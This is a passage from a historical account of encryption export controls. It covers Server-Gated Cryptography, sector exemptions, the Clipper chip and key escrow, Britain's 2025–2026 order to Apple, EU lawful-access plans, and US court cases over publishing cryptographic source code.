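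The website did this with a certificate. A certificate is a small file, signed by a company known as a certification authority, that links a website to its public key. Every secure site has one, and it lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right site. NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography*, a manual for network administrators, explains that the special certificate had to come from a trusted issuer and contain an additional entry that the browser would recognise. The process worked as follows:

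1. A bank applied to VeriSign, the main issuer of these certificates. VeriSign checked that the bank existed and had the right to use its web address, and that the government had approved it for strong encryption.
2. The bank installed the certificate on its server.
3. When a customer's browser connected, the server presented the certificate and the browser looked for the special entry.
4. If the entry was there, the browser and server used a 128-bit key for the session. Otherwise they settled on the strongest encryption that both had available without it, which generally meant 40 bits.

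The government kept control over who could issue the certificates. AP-Dow Jones' *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs* (1997) reports that VeriSign got its licence in July 1997 after the NSA and the FBI reviewed its plan.

In late 1998, a customer of a New Zealand bank could use an export version of Internet Explorer to pay an electricity bill under 128-bit encryption. New Zealand was on the government's list, and the browser used the stronger encryption when it found the bank's special certificate. If the customer then wrote to a friend through an email website, the same browser would use a 40-bit key, because email providers were not an approved sector and the site therefore had no special certificate.

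The software carries out the policy exactly in these cases, but not if the bank adds a page where customers can message each other and the customer writes to the friend there. The browser then finds the bank's certificate and encrypts the letter with 128 bits, as it did with the bill. The September rule prohibited this use, but the browser could not prevent it because the certificate showed only who ran the website. Server-Gated Cryptography enforced the limit on who could offer strong encryption, but relied on the bank to obey the limit on its use.

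This gap probably mattered less to the authorities than it may seem, because the encryption protected messages only between each customer and the bank. The bank's computer would have a readable copy that the police could ask for, which fitted the government's reason for trusting banks. If customers could have used the strong code to encrypt messages directly to each other, the bank would have had no readable copy to hand over.

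The arrangement clearly helped the banks, which could now rely on browsers that their customers already used or could easily get. Microsoft (1997), announcing its licence in June, said that American software for financial data had previously been limited to 64 bits. In September Microsoft (1997) said that more than 20 large banks would adopt the system, including banks in Mexico, Ecuador, Italy, South Africa and New Zealand. An executive of Bankers Trust Australia said that it removed the most critical obstacle to serving clients securely online. Microsoft chose which endorsements to publish. In one of them, a manager at Nedbank in South Africa said that the bank was already using a 128-bit product successfully, and that it welcomed the new system because customers would find a built-in browser feature easier to use. The exemption therefore made strong encryption more convenient for a bank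 that already had it.

The design also worked well when the government added new sectors. After the December rule, VeriSign could sell the certificates to merchants, health care organisations, insurers and American subsidiaries abroad, according to the news report *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*. Their customers did not need new browsers, because the old ones responded to the same certificate. Prices started at $895 a year, a negligible expense for a bank but possibly a noticeable one for a small shop.

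A sector rule built this way depended on keeping a capability switched off in software that people all over the world already had. Every export browser that contained the strong code had everything needed for 128-bit encryption. The control was a check in the program, and anyone who could alter the program could in principle remove it.

### Enforcing promises about use

Unless the product itself limited what people could do with it, the exemptions relied on customers to keep their promises. Under the Munitions List, the government made vendors partly responsible for enforcing those promises. An exporter could face civil and criminal penalties for not taking reasonable steps to enforce the limits in its sales contract, according to the National Research Council.

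Each remedy against a foreign buyer had a weakness. In a prosecution, courts differed on how far American law reached abroad, it was hard to collect a fine from a buyer with no assets in the United States, and the government needed an extradition treaty to bring a convicted person to an American prison. A ban on further American exports and on bidding for US government contracts would have worried a multinational bank far more than a small trading company, which could do without either. An appeal to the buyer's own government depended on that government's willingness to help. An exporter that sued could claim only for its own losses. A software company might lose nothing when a customer encrypted messages outside the approved use, and it had little reason to sue a paying customer.

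The committee reported that some analysts thought these remedies did too little to protect national security, while others defended them as a reasonable but imperfect attempt. The National Research Council noted elsewhere that individual licences with end-use checks suited products with both acceptable and undesirable uses, but only if other supplying countries also had effective controls.

With software, there was also little chance of noticing a breach. An intelligence agency might see that some traffic had become unreadable, but it could not tell from this which licensed copy was responsible.

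The 1998 rules kept the conditions but reduced the paperwork. The September rule ended the requirement for end-use certificates, which had applied to encryption exports to some countries since the Commerce Department took over these controls. The December rule prohibited customers from passing the encryption on, or using it for another purpose, without permission. Vendors had to report exports that went to health bodies and online merchants, but not those that went to banks or subsidiaries.

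PECSENC said that even these limited reports were difficult and sometimes impossible to produce. Mass-market vendors could seldom trace their final customers, so many exporters could not use the exemptions. The subcommittee gave two examples of how useless the reports could be. A vendor might cover itself by submitting the complete medical directories of all eligible countries, or it might truthfully report sending one CD to a company that then installed the program on 10,000 computers.

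The Bureau of Export Administration was more hopeful. In its 1999 report, it said that the United States could enforce the controls effectively, and that it expected help from foreign agencies because other countries had agreed to similar controls. This was not an independent assessment, since the law required the bureau to address enforcement if it wanted to keep the controls. Some of the other countries were also more permissive than the report suggests. PECSENC noted that Canada and Britain had indicated they would continue to allow exports of 128-bit mass-market software.

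### The growing list of sectors

The exemptions protected real transactions. From the middle of 1997, people in many countries could bank online with 128-bit encryption, while most other uses of an exported browser were limited to 40 bits. The government did not allow strong encryption for general commercial use until January 2000, so for about two and a half years the bank exemption gave some of the most sensitive traffic on the internet much better protection than the general rule allowed. This was a considerable benefit for a fairly small risk, because banks kept records and answered to regulators. Stronger encryption did not guarantee that people would bank online. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Techno-Boost for International Commerce* (1997), the accountant Mark Eckman said that the longer keys would help but that people's attitudes mattered more than the technology.

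But the sectors did not stay separate. In 1996 the National Research Council warned that electronic commerce would put financial information into many kinds of routine messages between shops, manufacturers, suppliers and their customers. It said connections among companies that were not banks might become as important as banking networks. The government had recently allowed one vendor to export software with strong encryption for internet commerce, but only a small part of each transaction message could be strongly encrypted. This compromise protects a credit card number but leaves much of the rest of the order exposed.

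The government responded by adding sectors. It began with cash machines and transfers between banks, extended the list to home banking in 1997, and added insurers, hospitals and merchants in 1998. Each addition required a definition, a set of permitted uses and a decision about who to leave out. The bank rule took 16 months even though officials had already decided what they wanted. In the Congressional Record for October 1998, a senator objected that Congress could not settle the encryption debate by giving some industries relief and denying it to others.

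Several months after the December rule, PECSENC asked for further exemptions. It wanted them for power suppliers, telephone companies, internet providers and transport, which it said were regulated at least as heavily as banks, and for friendly governments and international organisations such as NATO. It also argued that the merchants' exemption was too narrow to achieve its purpose. A shop could protect the page where a customer typed in a card number, but it could not use the same general-purpose encryption in the office systems where the number then went, so a thief could steal it there.

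PECSENC pointed out that individuals had gained least from the recent changes. They could use strong encryption with an approved organisation but not with each other, because the exemptions depended on belonging to a sector or having a regulator to vouch for the user, and a private person has neither. No exemption covered people who wanted to send private letters, talk to a lawyer or organise a political campaign, though their reasons for using strong encryption were as good as any shop's.

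The spread of exemptions also weakened the restrictions that remained. PECSENC argued that because so many sectors in the listed countries could receive strong encryption, it would eventually become widely available there. It said the government should recognise how hard it was to control a mass-market product after allowing exports even to a few sectors. These recommendations are unsurprising, since industry was well represented on PECSENC and wanted fewer controls. The practical point is still persuasive, because someone could copy a program lawfully installed at a hospital and use it on a home computer.

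Sales outside the exemptions still needed a licence. In the 1998 financial year the Bureau of Export Administration received 1,753 applications to export encryption. It approved 1,575, refused 13 and returned 165 without a decision. Officials reviewed each application individually and rejected very few, but the controls may still have had a substantial effect, because companies may not have applied for sales that they expected officials to block. PECSENC praised a flexible type of licence that covered many sales at once, and said that without it the changing rules could have brought exports to a halt.

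In September 1999 the government announced that it would drop most of the sector distinctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the new policy let companies export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries the government linked to terrorism. Foreign governments remained a separate category. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and browser makers no longer had to disable strong encryption abroad. Some certification authorities kept selling the special certificates, typically for much more than ordinary ones, although the two differed by only a few bits. The University of Cambridge advised website operators to refuse weak connections and tell visitors to upgrade their browsers.

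## Key escrow and key recovery

Each exemption for banks, hospitals or shops had to define who qualified and what they could do with strong encryption. The Clinton administration also tried key escrow, which needed no such definitions. Everyone would get the same strong encryption, and a third party would hold a copy of each user's key and give it to the police when the law allowed them to read that user's messages. Officials would not have to tell a bank's messages from a smuggler's when the product went on sale, because a judge would decide later, for each suspect, whether to allow access.

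According to the National Research Council, administration officials said they had seen three choices. They could do nothing and lose much of the value of wiretaps as encryption spread, promote weak encryption and leave businesses and private people exposed, or promote strong encryption with a spare key. They chose the third, partly because they hoped an approved product good enough for honest users would shrink the market for encryption without a spare key.

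### The Clipper chip

The first product was the Clipper chip, a chip for telephones that the White House announced on 16 April 1993. Two phones with the chip agreed on a new key for each call, the session key, and used it to scramble the conversation with an algorithm called Skipjack. Skipjack had 80-bit keys, and the machine that found a 56-bit key in 1998 would have needed about 430,000 years to try them all. The NSA, which developed the system, kept the algorithm secret so that foreign governments could not learn from it. A few outside experts with security clearances briefly reviewed the algorithm and found no method much quicker than trying every key.

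The factory built a different spare key, called the unit key, into each chip, and nobody could change it afterwards. The government planned to split each unit key into two parts and store one at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury, so that anyone who wanted the whole key would need both parts.

With every call the chip also sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its unit key, and the chip's serial number. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that was the same in every Clipper chip and that law enforcement officials also had. If the police tapped a suspect's line under a court order and heard only scrambled sound, they were to proceed as follows:

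1. They opened the access field with the family key, which gave them the serial number and the session key, still encrypted.
2. They sent the serial number and proof of the court order to the two departments.
3. Each department released its part of that chip's unit key.
4. The police put the parts together, used the unit key to recover the session key, and decrypted the call. The key from one phone gave them both sides of the conversation.

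One unit key decrypted every call on that phone, so a key the departments released for one investigation could also decrypt earlier calls that had been recorded, and later ones. The final procedures therefore required decryption equipment that would work only for calls made in the period the court had authorised. The government's own equipment had to enforce that limit, because the suspect's chip could not. The system also had an advantage for privacy, because an officer who wanted to listen without a warrant would have had to ask two departments for the key and leave a record.

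In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the access field and still encrypt their calls with the chip.

### Public response and sales

The government could not make private companies or individuals use Clipper without a new law, and the Clipper standard was optional even for federal agencies. A 1994 statute required telephone companies to decrypt calls for the police only if the companies had supplied the encryption themselves. The administration relied on the chip becoming popular. The standard let Clipper phones make Clipper-encrypted calls only to other phones with escrow, although the National Research Council pointed out that a different specification could have let them work with phones without it. If many people had bought Clipper phones, others would have had to accept escrow to talk to them securely.

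Public comments condemned the proposed standard almost unanimously, but the government adopted it in February 1994. Much of the criticism concerned the process. The NSA and the administration had worked out the plan with little or no contact with industry or academic researchers, who learned of it from an announcement in the *New York Times*. The advisory board that Congress had set up on government computer security had called for a national review of encryption policy in March 1992, more than a year before the announcement, according to congressional testimony by Walker (1994), a board member and head of a security company.

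Other objections concerned the two departments that held the keys. The Treasury had law enforcement powers and could conduct wiretaps in some circumstances, so it might have had to rule on requests from its own investigators. Both departments answered to the president, and critics recalled past attempts by the president's office to use the tax service against political enemies. The law would also have protected the departments from civil claims by people whose keys they wrongly disclosed. The National Research Council thought the best counterargument was that voters can replace a government that abuses its power.

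By early 1996, AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its Surity 3600 secure telephone devices across four models, two of which had no Clipper chip. The Clipper-only model went mainly to the US government. AT&T did not hide the chip, but it did not feature it in its sales literature, so buyers had to know to ask about it.

The government was a better customer for Fortezza, a card that plugged into a computer and used Skipjack and the same escrow arrangements to protect data. The NSA's second request to suppliers was for 750,000 cards for a Defense Department message network. The administration could give its own employees escrowed encryption, but it had no similar power over the people whose conversations the police wanted to hear.

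### Escrow in exported software

Adding a chip to a product was expensive, and by then most business encryption was in software. In July 1994 Vice President Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell of Washington State that the government would work with industry on a different system. It would run in software as well as hardware, use no secret algorithm, be voluntary and exportable, and allow private companies to hold the keys. Opponents called it "Clipper II".

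After about a year with little public discussion, the administration offered exporters a bargain. They could sell software with 64-bit keys as easily as 40-bit software, provided that the keys were "properly escrowed". A 64-bit key takes nearly 17 million times as much work to find as a 40-bit one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department, published draft criteria in November 1995:

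- The encryption would not work until the user's keys were with an escrow agent. The US government had to certify the agent, or a foreign government with a suitable agreement had to do so.
- Each encrypted message or file had to identify the agent and the key, and the agent's key had to open what the user received as well as what the user sent.
- During an authorised investigation, the police could recover many keys without presenting their authority again each time.
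- The key could have no more than 64 bits, and the product could not encrypt the same data several times over to gain strength.
- The product could exchange encrypted messages only with other products that met the criteria.
- It had to resist any change that would disable these features.

The 64-bit limit probably stayed in the proposal so that the NSA could still break messages without asking anyone for the keys. Key length does not matter to someone who can get a copy of the key, but it matters a great deal to an intelligence agency that collects traffic in bulk. Clipper's designers had planned for requests about one suspect at a time, and the National Research Council judged that escrow would do little for large-scale foreign intelligence without wholesale access to keys.

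Under the compatibility rule, a French firm that bought the American program could not use it to exchange encrypted messages with a supplier who had an ordinary program from another country. The firm would also have to trust an agent approved by the US government or by a government that had an agreement with the United States. American companies doubted that foreign customers would buy encryption on those terms. One large manufacturer told the National Research Council that the government's version of escrow might differ so much from what businesses needed that customers would have to run two systems.

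Researchers proposed designs that addressed some of these concerns. In one, from the company Trusted Information Systems, each message carried its own session key, encrypted with the outside agent's public key, and the agent decrypted it on receiving a valid request. The agent therefore did not need to store users' keys, but anyone who stole its private key could read every message sent this way. The cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested escrowing most of each key. With a 256-bit key, for example, an agent might hold 216 bits. The police would get those bits from the agent and find the other 40 by trying every possibility, which was easy for one suspect but would take a great deal of computing for millions of people. A thief without access to the agent would have to search for all 256 bits, which was infeasible.

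### The promise of key recovery

In 1996 the administration replaced the term "key escrow" with "key recovery". The new term described a feature with a real use, since a company may need a spare key to its own files if an employee dies or loses a password. Banks had bought systems with this feature for years. The change also let the government move away from the idea of officials holding everyone's keys, because a private agent, or in some cases the company itself, could now hold them.

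Gore announced the policy on 1 October 1996, and the Commerce Department published the rule on 30 December. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies could export products of any key length if the products had a key recovery system. For the next two years, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, after a single review, if they promised to develop it within that time. Licences lasted six months, and the government would refuse to renew them for companies that fell behind on their promised schedules. A foreign government that wanted a key would have to apply to an American court.

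Under the earlier controls, permission to export had depended on the finished product or the customer, but the new rule made permission to export one product depend on what the company would design next. The rule was also meant to reach the home market, since few companies made separate versions for export and a feature that exporters had to develop would probably appear in American products too.

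Industry agreed that many customers would want spare keys for stored data, and said the market would supply them without a rule. Demand for spare keys to communications was much less certain. A company that loses the key to its encrypted accounts can no longer read them, but someone whose encrypted call fails can call again, so a spare key to a call is useful mainly to an outsider who wants to listen. Companies also objected to the U.S. government deciding who could hold keys, and thought nobody abroad would buy a product whose key that government could obtain.

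Some companies complied with the key recovery policy while arguing against it. In 1996 a group of them formed the Key Recovery Alliance to identify the obstacles to making key recovery products that people would buy.

### The dispute over spare keys

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at Georgetown University, was the best-known academic supporter of escrow. In *Crime and Crypto on Information Superhighway*, she writes that encryption protects against espionage, sabotage and fraud but can also enable crime and interfere with foreign intelligence. She and the FBI believed Clipper would give users stronger encryption than the Data Encryption Standard while preserving the court-supervised power to tap telephones that Congress had granted police in 1968.

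Opponents often replied that any sensible criminal would avoid phones with escrowed keys. Senior officials accepted that some would, but they were thinking of the much larger number who used whatever was at hand and already talked on phones the police could tap. The National Research Council found this plausible, and added that a false sense of security might make such people talk more freely. A careful criminal might also have to call outsiders who had no special equipment, and the police could listen to those calls.

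This argument works only if the products at hand have spare keys. As long as escrow was voluntary and unpopular, the careless criminal's phone or email program would have no spare key either. Critics suspected that the government would eventually ban encryption without one, although officials had denied planning this. On 3 September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted manufacturers to build key recovery into encryption products sold in the United States, including imports. Gore said this was the FBI's view and did not change the administration's policy.

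*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, a 1997 report by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists including Diffie, Blaze and Schneier, set out the technical case against these systems. It examined what would be needed to meet the government's stated requirements, such as quick access at any hour without the user's knowledge. The system would need many agents to serve many thousands of police forces and a huge number of products across many countries, and each agent would have to verify requests within a couple of hours. The stored keys would attract thieves and corrupt insiders, who could read users' messages without access to the users' computers.

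They also argued that key recovery removes a useful protection. Many systems make a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so an intruder who later breaks into the computer cannot read old messages. A recovery system has to keep a copy of the key, or the means to rebuild it, for as long as the police might want it.

Supporters replied that split keys, audits and strict procedures could make the danger small. The National Research Council thought such procedural risks tended to become real problems over time, but that only experience running a system could show how serious they were. It recommended that the government experiment with escrow rather than promote it aggressively. Clipper phones sold too poorly to provide that experience, and no country has since run a general escrow system for the public's communications, so the technical case still rests on reasoning and comparable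 systems.

Experience with comparable systems gives the critics some support. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), written by most of the same experts with Landau, Green and others, returned to the question after Apple and Google had begun encrypting phone contents by default and police chiefs had asked for a way in. It cites a Greek mobile network where, in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the functions built for lawful wiretaps and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The case shows that attackers look for built-in access and can use it undetected for months, but it does not show how often they would succeed against a well-run system.

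"Keys Under Doormats" argued that requiring companies to give governments access to encrypted data would do more harm in 2015 than in 1997, because far more of the economy depended on networks and deleting session keys had become standard practice. It also raised a problem that the Clipper plan had barely addressed. A messaging service operates in many countries, each with its own police and courts, and if one government can demand access, others will ask for it too.

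Much of the disagreement over Clipper depends on what each side compares it with. In 1993 almost all telephone calls were unencrypted, and anyone could listen in by attaching a pair of clips at a junction box. Clipper would have been much more secure than those calls, but less secure than the same phone without an escrowed key. The comparison with unencrypted calls was reasonable while hardly anyone used encryption, and became weaker as ordinary products began to include it.

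A design mandate thus avoids the difficulty with exemptions, since nobody has to decide whether ordering a part is commerce or engineering. But it builds the same opening into the messages of banks, hospitals and smugglers, so every user bears the risk that someone unauthorised will find it.

### The end of the American proposals

The administration abandoned key recovery in stages, without losing a vote on it. Congress passed no encryption law. The House Intelligence Committee approved an amendment along the lines Freeh wanted, while other members of Congress backed bills that would have prohibited mandatory key recovery. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy to oppose mandatory recovery and export controls. Its members included Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, so the administration faced opposition from both the software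 industry and conservatives who distrusted federal power.

That spring Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. Reinsch, who ran the export controls, later said the administration was no longer looking for a legislative solution. In the middle of the year the government declassified Skipjack, ending the secrecy that had put off many cryptographers.

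Exporters had been given two years, until December 1998, to develop key recovery. The administration dropped this condition for 56-bit products in September, after the EFF's machine had shown how little protection 56-bit keys gave. It is therefore unknown how many companies would have kept their promises, or how officials would have treated those that did not. Products that gave a third party access to the keys or the readable text kept an advantage until the general relaxation of January 2000, because they could be exported at any strength to 46 countries.

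In July 1998, a group of software companies proposed a compromise they called a "private doorbell". Under a court order, a network operator would capture a suspect's data before encrypting it and sending it over the internet. No one would hold a spare key, but the method would work only if the network operator did the encrypting. In September 1999, President Clinton sent Congress a bill that would have set rules on access to keys that people had chosen to leave with third parties, and provided $80 million over four years to help the FBI cope with encryption. Congress never took up the bill, but it shows how far the government had moved from trying to change everyone's products towards improving its own skills.

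### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has gone further than the Clinton administration, because its home secretary can order a company to keep a way into its service. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the home secretary to issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications company to be able to carry out warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal, but it may not tell anyone about the notice without permission.

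In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice, which demanded the ability to reach data worldwide that users had protected with Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service keeps the encryption keys on the user's own devices. Apple normally holds keys to much of what people store in iCloud and can decrypt that data in response to a warrant, but it cannot do so when this setting is on.

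Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February, though it remains available elsewhere. Apple could not legally give the reason, but it said in a statement quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. As far as is publicly known, the government did not get a spare key to the strong version. People in Britain who had not already switched the feature on now have only the weaker version, whose keys a thief could try to steal from Apple.

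Apple, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, and two individuals challenged the order. Most foreign objections came from the US government, which had promoted the same idea 30 years earlier. President Trump compared the order to something one hears about in China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door that would have exposed Americans' data. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) sets out these reports and records that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a "change of circumstances" and that Apple brought a second in July 2026. Keenan and Basri infer that American pressure led the government either to withdraw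 the first order and issue another or to change it substantially.

Until November 2026 the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. Shortly before a hearing in September, two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress. On 19 November the tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirmation would harm national security, and stated that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to consider that question in the first half of 2027. Some of the evidence will remain secret.

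The government's case resembles the one Denning and the FBI made in the 1990s. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a spokesperson's argument that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that the online world should be no different. On this account, the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has long used to help the police. This description is fair for ordinary iCloud accounts, but it leaves out users who chose the stronger setting so that neither Apple nor anyone who broke into Apple would have that ability.

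Some British intelligence officials had been more open than their government on the question of secrecy. Martin recalls a 2018 essay by technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who thought that no such scheme was likely to stay secret and that its discovery would not drive criminals to other services. If they were right, publishing the terms of such orders would do little harm to police work and would let independent experts look for flaws, as Blaze did with Clipper.

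### Lawful access in the European Union

The European Union has not yet chosen a method for giving police access to encrypted data. In a plan published in June 2025, the European Commission (2025) promised a "technology roadmap" on encryption for 2026, which would identify and assess ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The group advising it was to include specialists in encryption and fundamental rights as well as police. The plan also supports research into new decryption capabilities, according to eucrim's *Commission Roadmap on Access to Data for Law Enforcement Purposes*. Better tools for breaking into a seized phone need not involve deliberately weakening other people's encryption, so the Commission could support this research without asking manufacturers to provide keys.

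Security specialists objected to the wording before any method had been proposed. In a letter that appears in Statewatch's *"Deep concern" over EU's plan "to weaken or circumvent encryption"*, civil society groups, companies and experts warned of the effect on end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating hold the keys. In a milder comment published by the Austrian computer emergency team CERT.at (2025), the writer understood the frustration of the police but thought that some of the proposals directly conflicted with core principles of cybersecurity.

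A separate European dispute is over searching for illegal content without a warrant against a particular person. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law had let online platforms voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In June 2026, governments were considering reviving it, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). The European Parliament accepted a further extension and dropped its earlier insistence on judicial review, but asked for encrypted communications to be excluded, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Under that proposal, platforms could keep scanning unencrypted messages but would have no legal cover for scanning encrypted ones.

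## Source code, published research and the courts

Key limits, exemptions and escrow all applied to products, which a company had to build and sell before anyone abroad could use them. But a competent programmer who reads a clear description of an encryption algorithm can write the program. The US arms regulations therefore covered "technical data" as well as equipment. Disclosing such data to a foreigner could count as an export, even inside the United States, so on a literal reading a conference talk on cryptography needed a licence.

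### The dispute over academic research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers on cryptography at a symposium planned for that October at Cornell University might break the arms export law. He gave only his home address, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The NSA's internal history, since declassified, supports this finding but adds that he had already been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was looking for ways to stop cryptography from going public.

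Martin Hellman and two of his graduate students at Stanford had work to present at Cornell. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), he also told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. He advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

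The government could also restrain inventors through the patent system. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The order gave no reasons and no end date. After protests the office withdrew it in June 1978, and that October it lifted a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler.

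In May 1978 the Justice Department told the White House that the licensing rules for cryptographic information, including research, were presumptively unconstitutional. The rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak, and American courts are less willing to accept this than any other form of censorship. The department thought the government might save the rules by defining its standards precisely and promptly taking each refusal to a judge.

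The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) concluded that the government could require a licence from an American firm that contracted to help a foreign arms maker, because the advice was part of a deal, but not from a person with no foreign connections who published something that a foreigner might later use in making arms. In a 1978 case about an aerospace company, an appeals court had ruled that where information had both peaceful and military applications, the exporter must have known, or had reason to know, of the forbidden use. The department questioned this in a footnote because it thought the danger came from the technical capacity that the help created abroad, whatever the recipient intended at the time.

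Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the month of Meyer's letter, first had his lawyers draft a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms for violators. Nobody in Congress seems to have considered it seriously. Inman then turned to the academics. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until a vice chancellor asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth.

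The talks led the American Council on Education to set up a study group in 1980. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director, but nobody had to follow the advice. Hellman supported the scheme. Davida, the only member of the group to vote against it, feared that it would lead to compulsion.

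By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two and resolved both with the authors. Wallerstein attributes this to unusual conditions. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency also understood the subject and objected to very little. It had begun to fund open research, and it helped Adi Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application.

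The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through as the field grew. In a sense one already had when the agency reviewed the grant proposal behind RSA, the public-key method based on large primes, and passed it without comment because the wording was so general. In 1977 RSA's inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

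Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. The scheme relied on the goodwill of a small group of professors and had little to offer a software company or a programmer who wanted to give a program away.

### PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, was among those who gave programs away. His Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) encrypted email with methods from the open academic literature and keys far longer than 40 bits. He hurried to finish it in 1991 because a Senate bill contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should let the government obtain readable text. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, says he sent it to two friends on 5 June 1991. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists around the world could reach. The other posted it on Usenet, a system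 of internet discussion groups, labelled "US only", but the label could not stop anyone abroad from downloading it.

Programmers in several countries improved PGP, and it became a common way to encrypt email worldwide. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over PGP's spread abroad. He thought the case had helped the program by giving it a "forbidden" flavour. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) thanked other contributors by name but left out Hal Finney, who lived within reach of American prosecutors.

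Zimmermann published PGP's entire source code as a book. The State Department had already allowed exports of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, and Zimmermann thought it would be politically difficult for officials to ban a book that anyone could borrow from a library. A reader abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that activists later did this with a newer version of PGP, taking 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code to Norway.

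On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors announced that they would not charge Zimmermann. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) notes that the prosecutors gave no reasons and cautioned against inferring any change of policy. Nobody had tested in court whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that the government still had no clear answer.

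### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three other Americans sued the government instead of waiting to be prosecuted. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a diskette containing source code printed in *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classed the diskette as a munition. Its lawyers argued that the diskette was functionally different from the book and that the rule restricted speech only incidentally. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the source code, but found that the rule was aimed at what the code could do and so had to pass only a fairly lenient test. Karn appealed. In January 1997, after control of commercial encryption had moved to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back without deciding it.

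Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He asked the State Department about five items: a paper, two source code files and two sets of instructions in English. In 1993 it told him all five were munitions. After he sued, it said it had meant only the two source code files.

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein, holding in 1996 that source code was speech and in 1997 that the Commerce Department's new rules were also an unconstitutional prior restraint. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein-v-USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government argued that a user could easily compile source code into a running program, but the judges answered that programmers also write it for other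 people to read. They expressly did not rule on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A few months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls before that panel had ruled.

Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export the programs in electronic form. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him because he considered source code mainly functional, like a device. An appeals court reversed this in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the district judge to reconsider under the relaxed rules.

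One judge upheld the controls, other judges struck them down in a ruling that their court later withdrew, and a third court recognised source code as speech without deciding whether the controls were lawful. The Supreme Court never took up the question. The ruling in Junger's case is still binding in four states, but it gives limited protection, because the government can regulate speech that also has a practical function if its reason is important enough and unrelated to the ideas expressed. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

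### Why published material was exempt

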